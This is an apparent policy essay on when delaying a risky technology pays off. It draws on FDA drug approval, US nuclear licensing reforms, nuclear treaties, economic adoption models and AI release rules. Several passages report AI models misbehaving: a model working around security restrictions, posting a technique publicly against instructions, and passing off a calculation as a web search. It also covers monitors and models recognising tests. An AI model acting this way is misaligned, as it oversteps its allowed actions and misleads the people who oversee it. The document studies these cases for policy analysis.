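A company that rushes its application can lose more time than it saves, because rejection often leads to a long delay. In *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval*, Sacks and Shamsuddin (2014) examined 302 first applications for new drugs. The FDA approved half at the first attempt and another 71 later, after a median delay of 435 days. With a delay that long, a company that could apply three weeks earlier by cutting corners on its safety data would expect to lose time overall if doing so raised its chance of rejection by more than about 5 percentage points.

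Lawsuits come later and have a mixed record. *Annotation analysis for testing drug safety signals using unstructured clinical notes* reports that the painkiller Vioxx stayed on the market for four years despite early signs of heart attacks, and that the diet drugs known as fen-phen were on sale for more than 24 years before a $14 billion settlement. Merck agreed in 2007 to pay $4.85 billion over Vioxx, about two years of the drug's peak sales. In the two-lab example, a penalty has to be several times larger than the prize, and harm also has to be provable in court. Epoetin, an anaemia drug, had been approved for 13 years before a report linked it to deaths and tumour growth in patients on chemotherapy, according to *Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers*.

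American dietary supplements are a rough test of how well lawsuits protect consumers when products need no approval. Since 1994, supplement makers have not had to prove safety or effectiveness before selling their products, although injured customers can sue. Several sold ephedra, a herbal stimulant, for weight loss while reports of heart attacks, strokes and deaths accumulated. The FDA had to prove the danger itself, and it did not ban ephedra supplements until 2004. Makers of frontier AI models are in a similar position, since they need no approval either.

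## What happens when nuclear regulation is speeded up?

Nuclear reactors, like new medicines, need a regulator's approval before anyone can use them. In the United States, that approval comes from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Since 2025 the Trump administration has pushed the NRC to decide faster, partly because technology companies want electricity for AI data centres. This worries people because of the NRC's history. Congress created the NRC because its predecessor both promoted reactors and checked their safety, but a 1979 inquiry found that the NRC still put licensing ahead of safety.

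### How a company gets a reactor licence

Traditionally a company needs two approvals. It first applies for a construction permit, which does not require complete design plans. Several years later, when it has built much of the plant, it applies for an operating licence, and NRC staff carry out the full safety review only at that stage. A company can instead apply for a combined licence, which covers both construction and operation, and can base its application on a design that the NRC has already certified.

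NRC staff review the plant's safety and environmental effects, and ask for more analysis where the company has not convinced them. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of part-time outside experts, gives its own opinion. Opponents can contest the application at a hearing. These hearings used to start only after the staff had finished their technical review, and often took years, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026). The NRC took nearly four years to license Vogtle 3 and 4, two large reactors in Georgia.

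### One agency with two jobs

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission produced nuclear weapons, developed civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety. During the 1960s critics charged that its rules on radiation, reactor safety and plant siting were too weak. By 1974 even supporters of nuclear power agreed that separate agencies should promote and regulate it, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history. Separation made sense because the public was unlikely to trust safety decisions from an agency that also promoted the technology.

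President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974, and the new arrangement began on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025). The NRC took over regulation, and a separate research agency took over development. That agency became part of the Energy Department in 1977.

### What the Three Mile Island inquiry found

On 28 March 1979, equipment failed at the Three Mile Island 2 reactor in Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and the reactor was severely damaged. President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny to investigate. Its *Report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island* (1979) says the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the cooling on. But it attributes the accident to their poor training, confusing procedures and, above all, attitudes at the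 NRC and in the industry.

The Kemeny Commission found the NRC "so preoccupied with the licensing of plants" that it did not put overall safety first. The staff could label a safety problem "generic" if it affected many plants, and a plant could then get its licence before the problem was solved. In 1976 the advisory committee asked for more study of possible accidents, including unlikely ones, before Three Mile Island 2 began commercial operation. The staff called this a generic issue, and the plant got its operating licence two years later with the question still open. An AI developer can likewise release a new model without solving a weakness that all frontier models share, such as their ability to recognise tests.

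The commission also criticised the two-step licence. By the time of the full safety review, a company had spent or committed hundreds of millions of dollars, which could make regulators reluctant to order major changes. The final tests of an AI model also come after the developer has paid for training.

More review time would not have fixed everything. Thirteen months before the accident, an engineer at the company that supplied the reactor warned that operators at another plant had wrongly turned off the emergency cooling, but nobody sent operators new instructions. An NRC inspector raised the same incident for about five months and got a meeting with two commissioners only a week before the accident. The Kemeny Commission's evidence concerns what an agency neglects when its staff treat issuing licences as their main job. The commission studied a single accident and did not find that the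 NRC had reviewed this plant too quickly.

Today's reformers can also cite the commission, which found that the NRC's rules had become so long and complex that companies worked hard to comply with them and mistook compliance for safety.

### Eighteen months to decide

The ADVANCE Act, which became law in July 2024, told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to license reactors efficiently, without unnecessarily limiting the benefits of nuclear energy, and gave it new powers to hire and pay staff. President Donald Trump went further on 23 May 2025 with Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). The NRC must now make a final decision on any new reactor within 18 months, and on an application to keep an existing reactor running within a year. It may pause these deadlines only if the applicant is at fault. Trump also ordered staff cuts, a smaller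 role for its advisory committee and a rewrite of the agency's regulations by 23 November 2026.

Trump's case for faster nuclear regulation resembles the complaint about the drug lag. Between 1954 and 1978 the United States authorised 133 reactors that companies later completed, but only two authorised since then have entered commercial operation. The order blames the NRC for guarding against "the most remote risks" while ignoring the harm from other energy sources, such as air pollution. It also argues that charging applicants by the hour rewards slow reviews.

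The order therefore enforces its deadlines by capping fees. Suppose a cap covers 10,000 hours of work and the staff find a problem that needs another 2,000. The NRC can't bill the company for those hours, so it must find the money elsewhere or leave the work undone. The FDA, by contrast, can extend its deadline for a major change to an application.

The table shows the main changes the NRC has made. Some only overlap steps or avoid repeated work, as vaccine makers did in 2020.

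| Change | Final in | How it saves time | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed caps on fees | Mid-2026 | The NRC has a reason to finish sooner | Hours for unexpected problems |
| Companies may reuse tests done for the Energy Department or the Pentagon | October 2026 | They need not repeat the work | A fresh look, if the NRC defers to those departments |
| Hearings start before the staff finish their review | November 2026 | The steps overlap | Opponents may have to argue before they can read the full review |
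| Narrower role for the advisory committee | November 2026 | The experts examine fewer cases | Outside opinion on cases that look routine |

The NRC expects most contested hearings to take about 11 to 13.5 months and the simplest to take less than six, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). The new schedules apply to cases that open on or after 3 December 2026.

The order also directed the NRC to reconsider its assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation carries some risk. In January 2026 the Energy Department dropped its own rule that operators must keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable". The industry had argued that the rule was too burdensome and that higher doses would still be safe. If the NRC does the same, reviews may get shorter, but the reactors that pass them will have met a weaker standard.

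The NRC's rewrite of its reactor rules is late. According to Newsroom America, the agency proposed a broad overhaul on 11 September 2026, ten weeks before the deadline for finishing it. The White House caused some of the delay. Since February 2025, it has reviewed all significant draft rules from independent agencies. The commissioners were ready to publish a draft rule on fusion power in May 2025, but it was still under White House review the following February.

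### Four test reactors by 4 July

A separate order in May 2025 directed the Department of Energy to get at least three new test reactors to criticality, the point at which a nuclear chain reaction sustains itself, by 4 July 2026, the country's 250th birthday. The Department of Energy (2026) announced that four had done so. According to POWER's *Aalo Atomics’ Test Reactor Reaches Criticality at INL* (2026), Antares Nuclear reached criticality on 4 June, Valar Atomics on 18 June, Deployable Energy on 30 June and Aalo Atomics twenty minutes into 4 July. Aalo had broken ground only eight months earlier.

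The companies could move so fast in large part because the Energy Department authorised the tests itself, so they did not need NRC licences. This puts safety approval back in a department whose job is to promote nuclear energy.

All four reached criticality at "zero power", producing almost no heat. New Atlas' *Modular next-gen US nuclear reactor goes critical* (2026) compares this with getting a car engine to turn over for the first time. Such a test checks the physics of the core but needs no active flow of coolant, so it shows little about how a reactor would behave if its cooling failed, as it did at Three Mile Island. Valar had aimed to produce power by 4 July. In POWER's *Valar Atomic's Ward 250 Becomes Second Reactor to Go Critical* (2026), the company says, "Criticality proves the physics; power operations prove the engineering." The government met its goal, but it had chosen one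 that companies could reach without showing that their reactors can run safely.

### What the critics object to

Many of the objections concern the NRC's independence. Allison Macfarlane, who chaired the agency under President Obama, says in *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026) that she does not consider it independent if the White House or another department can direct its work. Three serving officials said anonymously that the agency makes major decisions only with the consent of the Energy Department or the White House. In June 2025, Trump fired Chris Hanson, a Democratic commissioner who had spoken out against cuts to the federal workforce.

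David Wright, who chaired the NRC in 2025, told senators that an Energy Department lawyer had expected the agency to "rubber-stamp" reactors that the department or the Pentagon had already approved, and that he had refused. Another person familiar with the meeting says Wright misdescribed a proposal for the agencies to review designs at the same time. Steve Burns, another former chair, welcomed the NRC's guidance on working alongside the two departments, but said the test would be what the NRC decides about designs the departments have already approved.

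The NRC also had a net loss of about 500 staff between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement, according to *Nuclear Power*, a report by the GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The agency had barely used its new hiring powers, apart from paying $335,000 in bonuses to 18 people. Bradley Crowell, a Democratic commissioner, told senators in May 2026 that those who left were "the very senior, most experienced folks", according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*.

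In November 2026 the NRC issued a construction permit, ahead of schedule, for four small reactors of a design never before built in the United States, beside a chemical plant in Seadrift, Texas. Lyman (2026), in *Approval of Construction of Four Containment-Free Reactors is Another Clear Sign*, calls the approval "reckless". Edwin Lyman directs nuclear safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns on the issue. The reactors have no containment, the strong building that keeps radioactive material in after an accident. Designs like this one rely instead on fuel particles coated in carbon and ceramic, which their developers expect to hold the radioactive material even at extreme temperatures.

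### What supporters answer

Supporters reply that the NRC was slow even when it had far more people. It had about 4,000 staff by 2010 and still took nearly four years over Vogtle. In 2026, with about 2,500, it approved construction of a small reactor, the BWRX-300, in 14 months, four months early. Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026) makes this argument and adds that most people the auditors interviewed were not worried about the agency's ability to ensure safety. But the auditors thought it was too soon to tell whether streamlining had made up for the lost staff.

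The comparison with Vogtle exaggerates the gain, because those reactors received combined licences to build and operate, while the BWRX-300 has only a construction permit and still needs an operating licence. The NRC's earlier estimate of 36 months for the same permit is a fairer baseline, and the agency finished 22 months sooner than that.

The NRC also says that applicants must meet the same requirements as before, and that its staff will still independently review any data from the other departments. Nobody can yet check how well this works. If hurried reviews raised the chance of a serious accident from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 per reactor per year, ten reactors would still have a 90% chance of running for ten years without one. A decade without an accident would therefore be weak evidence that the faster reviews were safe.

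### How much of this is about AI?

The opening paragraph of Trump's order lists AI among the industries that nuclear power could supply. Camacho reports that nuclear start-ups have drawn closer to technology companies that need electricity for AI, and that some prominent Silicon Valley investors have campaigned for faster permits. Aalo plans to sell its reactors to data centres. But the order also cites manufacturing, dependence on foreign rivals and the 2025 blackouts in Spain and Portugal, so AI is one of several motives.

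Demand for power has also helped to revive old plants. Holtec, a nuclear company, is trying to restart the Palisades reactor in Michigan, which closed in 2022. NRC inspectors found that staff in its supply chain and quality assurance departments hesitated to raise safety concerns because they feared retaliation, according to The National's *Palisades nuclear reactor restart continues despite work environment safety findings* (2026). The NRC found no violations and let the work continue. It did not blame the schedule in its letter, but an operator in a hurry depends on those same staff to report problems.

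Lyman doubts that faster licensing will produce many more reactors, because cheap natural gas and a shortage of finance also held the industry back. Events after 2007 support this, since the NRC expected at least 20 applications for 29 reactors and most of the projects were dropped. If Lyman is right, the country could weaken its safety review and gain little electricity.

### Five months for one treaty, eight years for another

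No international body can stop a state from approving an unsafe reactor. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes safety standards, but they bind a state only if it adopts them or accepts the agency's help with a project.

The Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not announce the accident until two days later, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. On 26 September, states adopted one convention that requires them to notify others of accidents that could spread radiation across borders, and another on emergency assistance. The notification convention took effect a month later. States did not adopt the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which covers how they regulate their own plants, until June 1994, and it took effect in October 1996.

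A duty to notify requires almost nothing of a government until it has an accident, and every government gains from its neighbours' warnings. The IAEA had also published voluntary guidelines on both notification and assistance before the disaster, so the negotiators had existing texts to work from. The safety convention, by contrast, concerned how states design, pay for and inspect their own power stations. Some states ran old Soviet-designed reactors that they could not afford to upgrade or close. Serious work on a text began only after a conference in 1991, and the convention sets general duties without penalties. Each state reports on its own plants, and the others ask questions at review meetings.

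One of those duties is to keep the regulator effectively separate from bodies that promote nuclear energy, a principle Congress also adopted in 1974. The United States is a party, so other states could ask about the Energy Department's influence over the NRC, but they could not force the United States to change anything.

The Chernobyl treaties suggest that governments would agree to report serious AI accidents to each other sooner than they would let outsiders judge how they license AI. The talks on autonomous weapons are harder because they aim to limit what states may do with their own arsenals, and no disaster like Chernobyl has sped them up.

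### Uranium can be counted, software can be copied

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The main objection to the analogy is that AI models are physically harder to monitor than nuclear material and reactors. Inspectors can weigh uranium and see a reactor from the road, and there are few reactors to watch (the United States had 72 in operation at the time of the Three Mile Island accident). An AI model is a file that anyone who holds it can copy, and it may run in thousands of places unknown to inspectors. Private companies also lead AI development, whereas governments controlled the early nuclear programmes, and states do not share a view of AI's dangers like the one that followed Hiroshima.

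Advanced chips are the closest thing AI has to uranium, since developers need them for training and only a few companies can make them. According to one of the works Hatz reviews, inspectors could verify an AI treaty about as well as a nuclear one if they focused on chips and prepared their methods early. However, chips are harder to detect than uranium because they give off no radiation, and controlling them is much less effective once someone has released a trained model's weights.

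Hatz argues that even where the nuclear analogy fails, it can show which policies to avoid. In 1946 the United States proposed putting dangerous nuclear activities under international control, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. A leading AI power that offered its rivals a similar bargain could expect a similar answer. Criticism of proposals for an AI version of the IAEA also helps by identifying which of the agency's methods depend on material that inspectors can count.

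The comparison between nuclear and AI regulation works better within one country. Nuclear regulators require a company to show that its risks are below a set limit before it may operate, and a government could require the same of an AI developer without having to count anything. The timetable would be harder to copy because new AI models come out so often, which is an equal obstacle to copying aircraft certification. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission saves time by certifying a reactor design once and reviewing later copies more quickly, which works only because the copies are nearly identical.

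## When is a delay worth its cost?

Testing an AI model for another month delays its benefits, as reviews of aircraft, medicines and reactors delayed theirs. Let p be the chance that the model has a serious defect nobody has found, d the share of remaining defects that testers find and remove in a month, L the loss if the defect reaches the public, and b the benefit people forgo for each month they wait. Another month of testing is worthwhile as long as p × d × L is greater than b.

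Suppose p is 1%, d is 20%, L is 1,000 and b is 1.

| Month of testing | Chance of a hidden defect at the start | Expected loss avoided | Benefit forgone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.8% | 1.60 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.64% | 1.28 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.51% | 1.02 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.41% | 0.82 | 1 |

Waiting is worthwhile for four months. If testers instead remove only 5% of the remaining defects each month, the first month of delay avoids a loss of 0.5 but costs 1, and later months avoid even less, so waiting is never worthwhile. The model is equally dangerous at the start in both cases, so the difference depends on how much people learn during the delay.

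A larger loss justifies a longer wait, but the wait grows more slowly than the loss because each month of testing leaves less to find in the next. If L were 100,000, a hundred times as much, waiting would be worthwhile for up to 24 months.

The calculation is different for a company that counts only its own losses. If it would lose 60, as in the two-lab example, the first month of delay reduces its expected loss by only 0.12, so a company that forgoes 1 a month by waiting releases at once.

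The formula's weak point is d, whose value nobody knows for a frontier model. Gan (2026) notes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. The value of d probably falls over time, since testers find the easy faults first. It can also be close to zero. For example, METR could not get a reliable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, and more days with the same tasks would not have helped.

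### Why permanent harm favours a slow start

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how fast an economy should adopt a powerful new technology. In their model, each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some of the sectors that switched cannot go back. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely.

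In one numerical example, a technology has a 20% chance of being disastrous, and if it is, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using it then cannot switch back, and the damage is one to five times a sector's output. If 20 years pass without a disaster, the probability that the technology is disastrous falls from 20% to about 8%.

By their formula, a sector where the damage would be twice its output should still be waiting in year 10. The new technology would raise its output by 6% that year, but the expected loss is 41% of a year's output. That loss is the product of a 0.66% chance that the disaster strikes that year, a 50% chance that the sector is then stuck with the technology, and a permanent loss worth about 126 years of output in present value. The gain exceeds the expected loss from about year 29. Safer sectors should switch earlier and riskier ones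 later, and the whole economy has switched after about 40 years.

Surprisingly, if the technology improves by 3.8% a year instead of 2.6%, full adoption should take almost 60 years. A technology that improves faster does more harm if it goes wrong, because the damage grows with its abilities. Its benefits also stretch so far into the future that a short delay at the start loses only a small part of them.

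These results depend heavily on three assumptions:

- Some sectors cannot go back. If all of them could, the expected loss in the formula would be zero and each sector should switch as soon as the new technology was better.
- The damage is large. If it is smaller than the technology's output, a gradual start is still best, but faster improvement becomes a reason to adopt sooner.
- People learn about the danger simply because time passes, at the same speed whether everyone uses the technology or nobody does.

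Acemoglu and Lensman defend the last assumption by saying that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. But they leave learning from early use to future work, and they stress that nobody knows the right values for their parameters. The forty-year figure is therefore an illustration, and it applies to an economy adopting a technology rather than a company choosing between three and four weeks of tests. In both cases, though, the reason to wait is to avoid getting stuck with a mistake.

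They also find that private firms adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage, and sometimes adopt it in the wrong order. A social media platform may profit from disinformation that is disastrous for a democracy.

### When only use reveals the harm

The economist Joshua Gans replied by changing the assumption about learning in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (2025). In his model, the chance of discovering a harm rises with the number of people using the technology, so society learns nothing about harms by waiting.

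Suppose a technology could be used for two equal periods. It brings a benefit of 1 per period, but there is a 30% chance that it is harmful and also does damage of 5 per period. On average it loses 0.5 per period, so a regulator who could learn nothing would ban it. Now suppose full use in the first period reveals whether it is harmful, and the regulator can then withdraw it. The first period loses 0.5 on average, and the second gains 0.7 on average because there is a 70% chance that the technology is harmless and stays in use. Trying it therefore gains 0.2 overall, whereas full use would lose 0.5 in each period if nobody could withdraw it.

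Gans compares how the prospect of learning should change first-period adoption under an "optimist" regulator, who would allow the technology on present evidence, and a "pessimist" regulator, who would not.

| How people discover harm | If they can undo adoption | If they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Only through real use | Adopt sooner | Optimists should slow down, pessimists may speed up |
| Through laboratory tests | No change | Optimists should slow down, no change for pessimists |

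Even when people can learn about an AI system only by using it, an optimist should hold back a little if the choice is permanent. Gans expects laboratory tests to work well for products such as drugs, but less well where an AI system changes how people behave, as in schools or on social media.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models the choice between scaling a technology up and waiting. Both teach people about the technology, but scaling up is irreversible and waiting delays the gains. The best policy in the model is a cap on how far a firm may scale up in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. This cap gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator does not know how the firm learns or how much it cares about harm to others. Going slowly also gives people time to build protections. The regulator must be able to see how far the firm has scaled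 up, and to stop it.

### What OpenAI learned from using its own models

The case for early release rests on safety as well as economic theory. OpenAI, which calls its approach iterative deployment, states in *How we think about safety and alignment* that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

OpenAI's best evidence on when a delay is worthwhile is *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). OpenAI gave some staff access to a model built to work alone for long periods. The model took unwanted actions that existing tests had missed, including working around security restrictions. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to keep following instructions for longer and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions instead of single ones. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the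 new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

This is good evidence that some faults appear only in use, although OpenAI was assessing its own work. It gives little support for a quick public release, because the model had few users and the company was watching and could stop it. The pause was also a delay, and a productive one, because by then the staff knew what to look for.

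Limited use can still have permanent effects. In one case the model posted a new training technique on a public website against its instructions. OpenAI quickly removed the post, but several people had already copied the technique into their own work. The technique was harmless, but a dangerous one would have spread the same way.

OpenAI has also shown that testers can learn, before release, some of what they would otherwise learn from real use. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes replaying past conversations with a new model in place of the old one. The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations to estimate how often the new model would misbehave in 20 ways, such as lying about its tools. The typical estimate was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, they might have predicted 15. The method would have caught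 the only new kind of misbehaviour that appeared in the period, in which a model used its browser as a calculator and presented this as a web search. The models also had trouble recognising the test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests, but it almost always recognised conventional tests.

Replaying conversations raises d in the formula, so each month of testing becomes worth more. The method relies on conversations from earlier releases, so iterative deployment has clearly helped here. But it cannot measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, and its largest errors were about ten times the typical error. If people send a model a billion messages a day, a fault that occurs once in 10 million messages will happen 100 times a day, and a replay of a million messages would most likely miss it.

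Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, has a different complaint about the policy (Fortune, 2025). He thinks the company's statement of it favours release unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. A 1% chance of a grave defect would not meet that standard, but in the example it justifies four months of testing.

In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Holden Karnofsky (2024) argues that companies should publish rough safety commitments, try them out and keep revising them, because a mature understanding of AI risk "could easily take decades". This is a strong argument against holding AI back until risk management is mature, but it has little bearing on a delay of a few months with a definite purpose. People sometimes cite Karnofsky in support of releasing models early, but he is writing about safety commitments, which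 a company can rewrite more easily than it can take back a dangerous model.

### Which harms can people put right?

The argument for learning from use depends on somebody being able to correct what goes wrong, which means both stopping the harm and undoing it.

| Harm | Can someone stop it? | Can someone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot presents a calculation as a web search | Yes, with an update | There is little to undo |
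| A bank's software wrongly refuses loans | Yes, once someone notices | Partly, by reconsidering and paying compensation |
| A hospital's software recommends the wrong treatment | Yes, by switching it off | Often not, for patients already harmed |
| Schools or hospitals come to depend on a system | Slowly, at a growing cost | Partly, by retraining staff |
| People copy the published weights of a dangerous model | No | No |
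| Someone uses a model's advice to spread a disease | The advice, but perhaps not the disease | No |
| A model escapes its developer's control | Perhaps not | Perhaps not |

For harms near the top, it is often better to release the software and monitor it than to wait. Suppose a fault in the hospital's software would do damage of 20 a month, and doctors would notice and report it after two months. The loss would be 40, and a month of testing would reduce the expected loss by only 0.08, far less than the benefit lost by waiting. But if nobody noticed for five years, the loss would be 1,200 and a month of testing would be worthwhile again. Monitoring after release can therefore replace some testing before it, provided that someone is actually checking for faults. A borrower who is wrongly refused a loan, for example, may never find out that the software made a mistake.

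For the harms at the bottom of the table, monitoring may only reveal damage that can't be undone, so Acemoglu and Lensman's reason for waiting applies in full. But a single general-purpose model can create harms at both ends of the table. It makes little sense to hold back the whole model for four months because of a fault in how it presents calculations, or to release it on day one because most of its faults are of that kind. The length of the delay should depend on the most serious defect that nobody could put right.

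Developers can also choose a form of release that they can reverse. The same evidence may justify offering a model on the company's own servers but not publishing its weights. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*) recommend trying a risky system on a limited group of users before a regulator decides whether to allow a full release. They cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as a voluntary version of such a trial. Their proposal works best when any harm from the trial can be undone, which would not be true of a cyberattack by a trial user.

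### Lost benefits, rivals and incumbents

Waiting also hurts people who would have benefited from an earlier release, as the drug lag did. This is a serious objection, and the formula fully accounts for it. If b were 3 instead of 1 in the first example, even one month would be too long. For most AI releases, though, users still have the previous model, so they lose only the difference between the two. If that difference is worth 0.5 a month, waiting is worthwhile for seven months. The loss is greater when the new model can do something valuable that no earlier one could, such as finding software flaws before attackers do.

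A delay also helps careless rivals. In Gan's earlier model, one careful lab achieved only about a quarter of the reduction in risk that a common rule would bring. The AI Futures Project puts the leading country four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, so its developers could spend one month on tests and stay ahead, but four months might use up the whole lead. The objection that delay helps rivals is therefore much stronger against long pauses than against the short testing windows that evaluators have complained about, and it does not apply to domestic rivals if a rule binds all the developers in a country.

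Rules on testing time could also protect incumbents. An established company can rely on income from its older models for three months, while a start-up with one product may run out of money. A new rule might even delay a challenger that was about to match a model the incumbent had already released. The evidence is thin and mostly comes from other fields. Gans cites a study in which patents on medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability. Conversely, the FDA's breakthrough designation helped inexperienced companies most.

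A rule can limit the problem by covering only the most capable models, as the EU's 10^25 threshold does, since few start-ups train those. The formula also suggests a shorter wait for a challenger. If a very similar model has been in use for a year without serious trouble, the chance of a hidden defect is probably lower, though not zero, because two models with the same abilities can have different faults.

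### When restraint helps and when it backfires

In a March 2026 essay, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity, examined slowdowns lasting years instead of months. He worries about losing control of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He starts from the premise that safety work takes time, and that if developers have too little time at one stage, the next may be fatal.

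Even a perfectly organised slowdown would do some harm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that safe superintelligence could greatly extend people's lives, so those who die during a delay lose that chance. Counting only people now alive, he concludes that delays of more than a few years are rarely worth it, even if the initial risk of disaster is very high. The answer depends on how fast the risk falls during the delay. Carlsmith estimates that each person has roughly a 0.75% chance of dying in each year of delay, and he allows for a further 0.1% yearly risk that some other catastrophe, such as a pandemic, ends civilisation's prospects. A year's delay is then worth it if it cuts the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Carlsmith, who gives more weight than Bostrom to future generations, thinks that is easy to achieve for a few years but perhaps not for decades, though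 this is a judgement because nobody has measured how fast the risk would fall.

Carlsmith also questions whether competitors must end up racing, as they do in the two-lab example. Suppose two countries each believe that the chance of human extinction is 50% if they build superintelligence first, 60% if the other does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is rushing, rushing too lowers the risk from 60% to 50%. But if the rival is going slowly, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, so a country may well prefer to hold back even without a treaty. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Each side's best choice is to copy the other, so a country that wrongly expects its rival to rush can start a race. This reasoning holds only if both sides believe in the danger, and Carlsmith concedes that one of them may not.

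A developer with a lead can slow down and spend it on safety without anyone else's agreement, but it gains only as much time as the lead allows, which may not be much. Carlsmith is more hopeful about national regulation, in which a neutral body decides when each company may go ahead, although developers in other countries could carry on. He fears several ways in which restraint could backfire:

- Enforcing a worldwide limit could concentrate power in one AI project or one dominant country.
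- Democracies could lose their lead to authoritarian states.
- Computing power and methods could keep improving during a pause, so that AI advances abruptly when it ends and society has had no time to adapt. People in the field call this an overhang.
- A longer wait means longer exposure to other dangers, which today's AI may be making worse.

He gives the most weight to the concentration of power. It mainly threatens international schemes, because within a country the regulator and the developers can be separate bodies. Rival states may not have an inspector they both trust. To approve a new model, an international body would need to see its developer's secrets, and leaked secrets would speed up any hidden project.

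Hidden projects also limit how long a pause can last. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a group with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Progress might slow during a pause because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, or speed up if AI did more of the research. Carlsmith concludes that a well-enforced limit on computing power could provide a few years, the most valuable ones for safety research. He doubts that anyone could enforce a pause of several decades.

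## Which rules already delay the release of AI models?

Most of the rules that governments had in place by December 2026 do not delay new models. The others have delayed them by days or weeks, whereas Carlsmith's pause would last for years.

A rule can slow a release by giving reviewers time to examine the model, by letting someone refuse the release, or by punishing companies that go ahead anyway. The table compares the main American and European rules for frontier models on those points. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the US Commerce Department office that tests frontier models.

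| Rule or agreement | Time for review before release | Who can refuse a release | If a company ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing agreements with CAISI | No fixed period | Only the company | No known penalty |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Up to 30 days, if the company offers access | Only the company | No penalty |
| US export controls | None (officials used them after release) | Commerce Department | Fines or prosecution |
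| US request to limit GPT-5.6 | About two weeks of limited release | Formally, only the company | No stated penalty |
| White House accord of September 2026 | None | Only the company | No penalty |
| California's SB 53 | None | Only the company | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | None | Only the company | Fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
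| EU duties for general-purpose models | None fixed by law | The company before release, the European Commission afterwards | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover |

### Testers who can only advise

Anthropic and OpenAI have let CAISI test their models before release since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public reporting on the tests and left out some frontier companies. Jurnalul's *Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech* reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI later signed agreements too. By then CAISI had done about 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models, but the government did not say which models.

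Outsiders therefore cannot check whether a CAISI test has ever postponed a release. CAISI has no authority to restrict a model, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, so it could not have ordered a postponement. If its testers found a serious fault three days before our company's 1 June launch, they could warn the company, but the company could still launch. The Atlantic Council also describes CAISI as underfunded and without a confirmed director. Testers who are short of staff and money find fewer faults in the same amount of time.

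### Thirty days at most

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers to show the government their most capable models early. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of cyber abilities to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A model with extensive knowledge of pathogens but weak hacking ability could therefore fall outside the framework.

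Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. An earlier draft of the executive order allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, and one early version would have made the review compulsory.

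The full 30 days would give outside testers more time than they usually get, but that is the maximum, and a company can offer five days instead.

Early access doesn't necessarily delay a release either. Suppose a company plans to give its model to trusted partners on 1 June. If it gives the agencies access on 2 May, while its own staff are still testing, they get 30 days and the release date stays the same. If it waits until its own tests end on 31 May, a 30-day review moves the release to 30 June.

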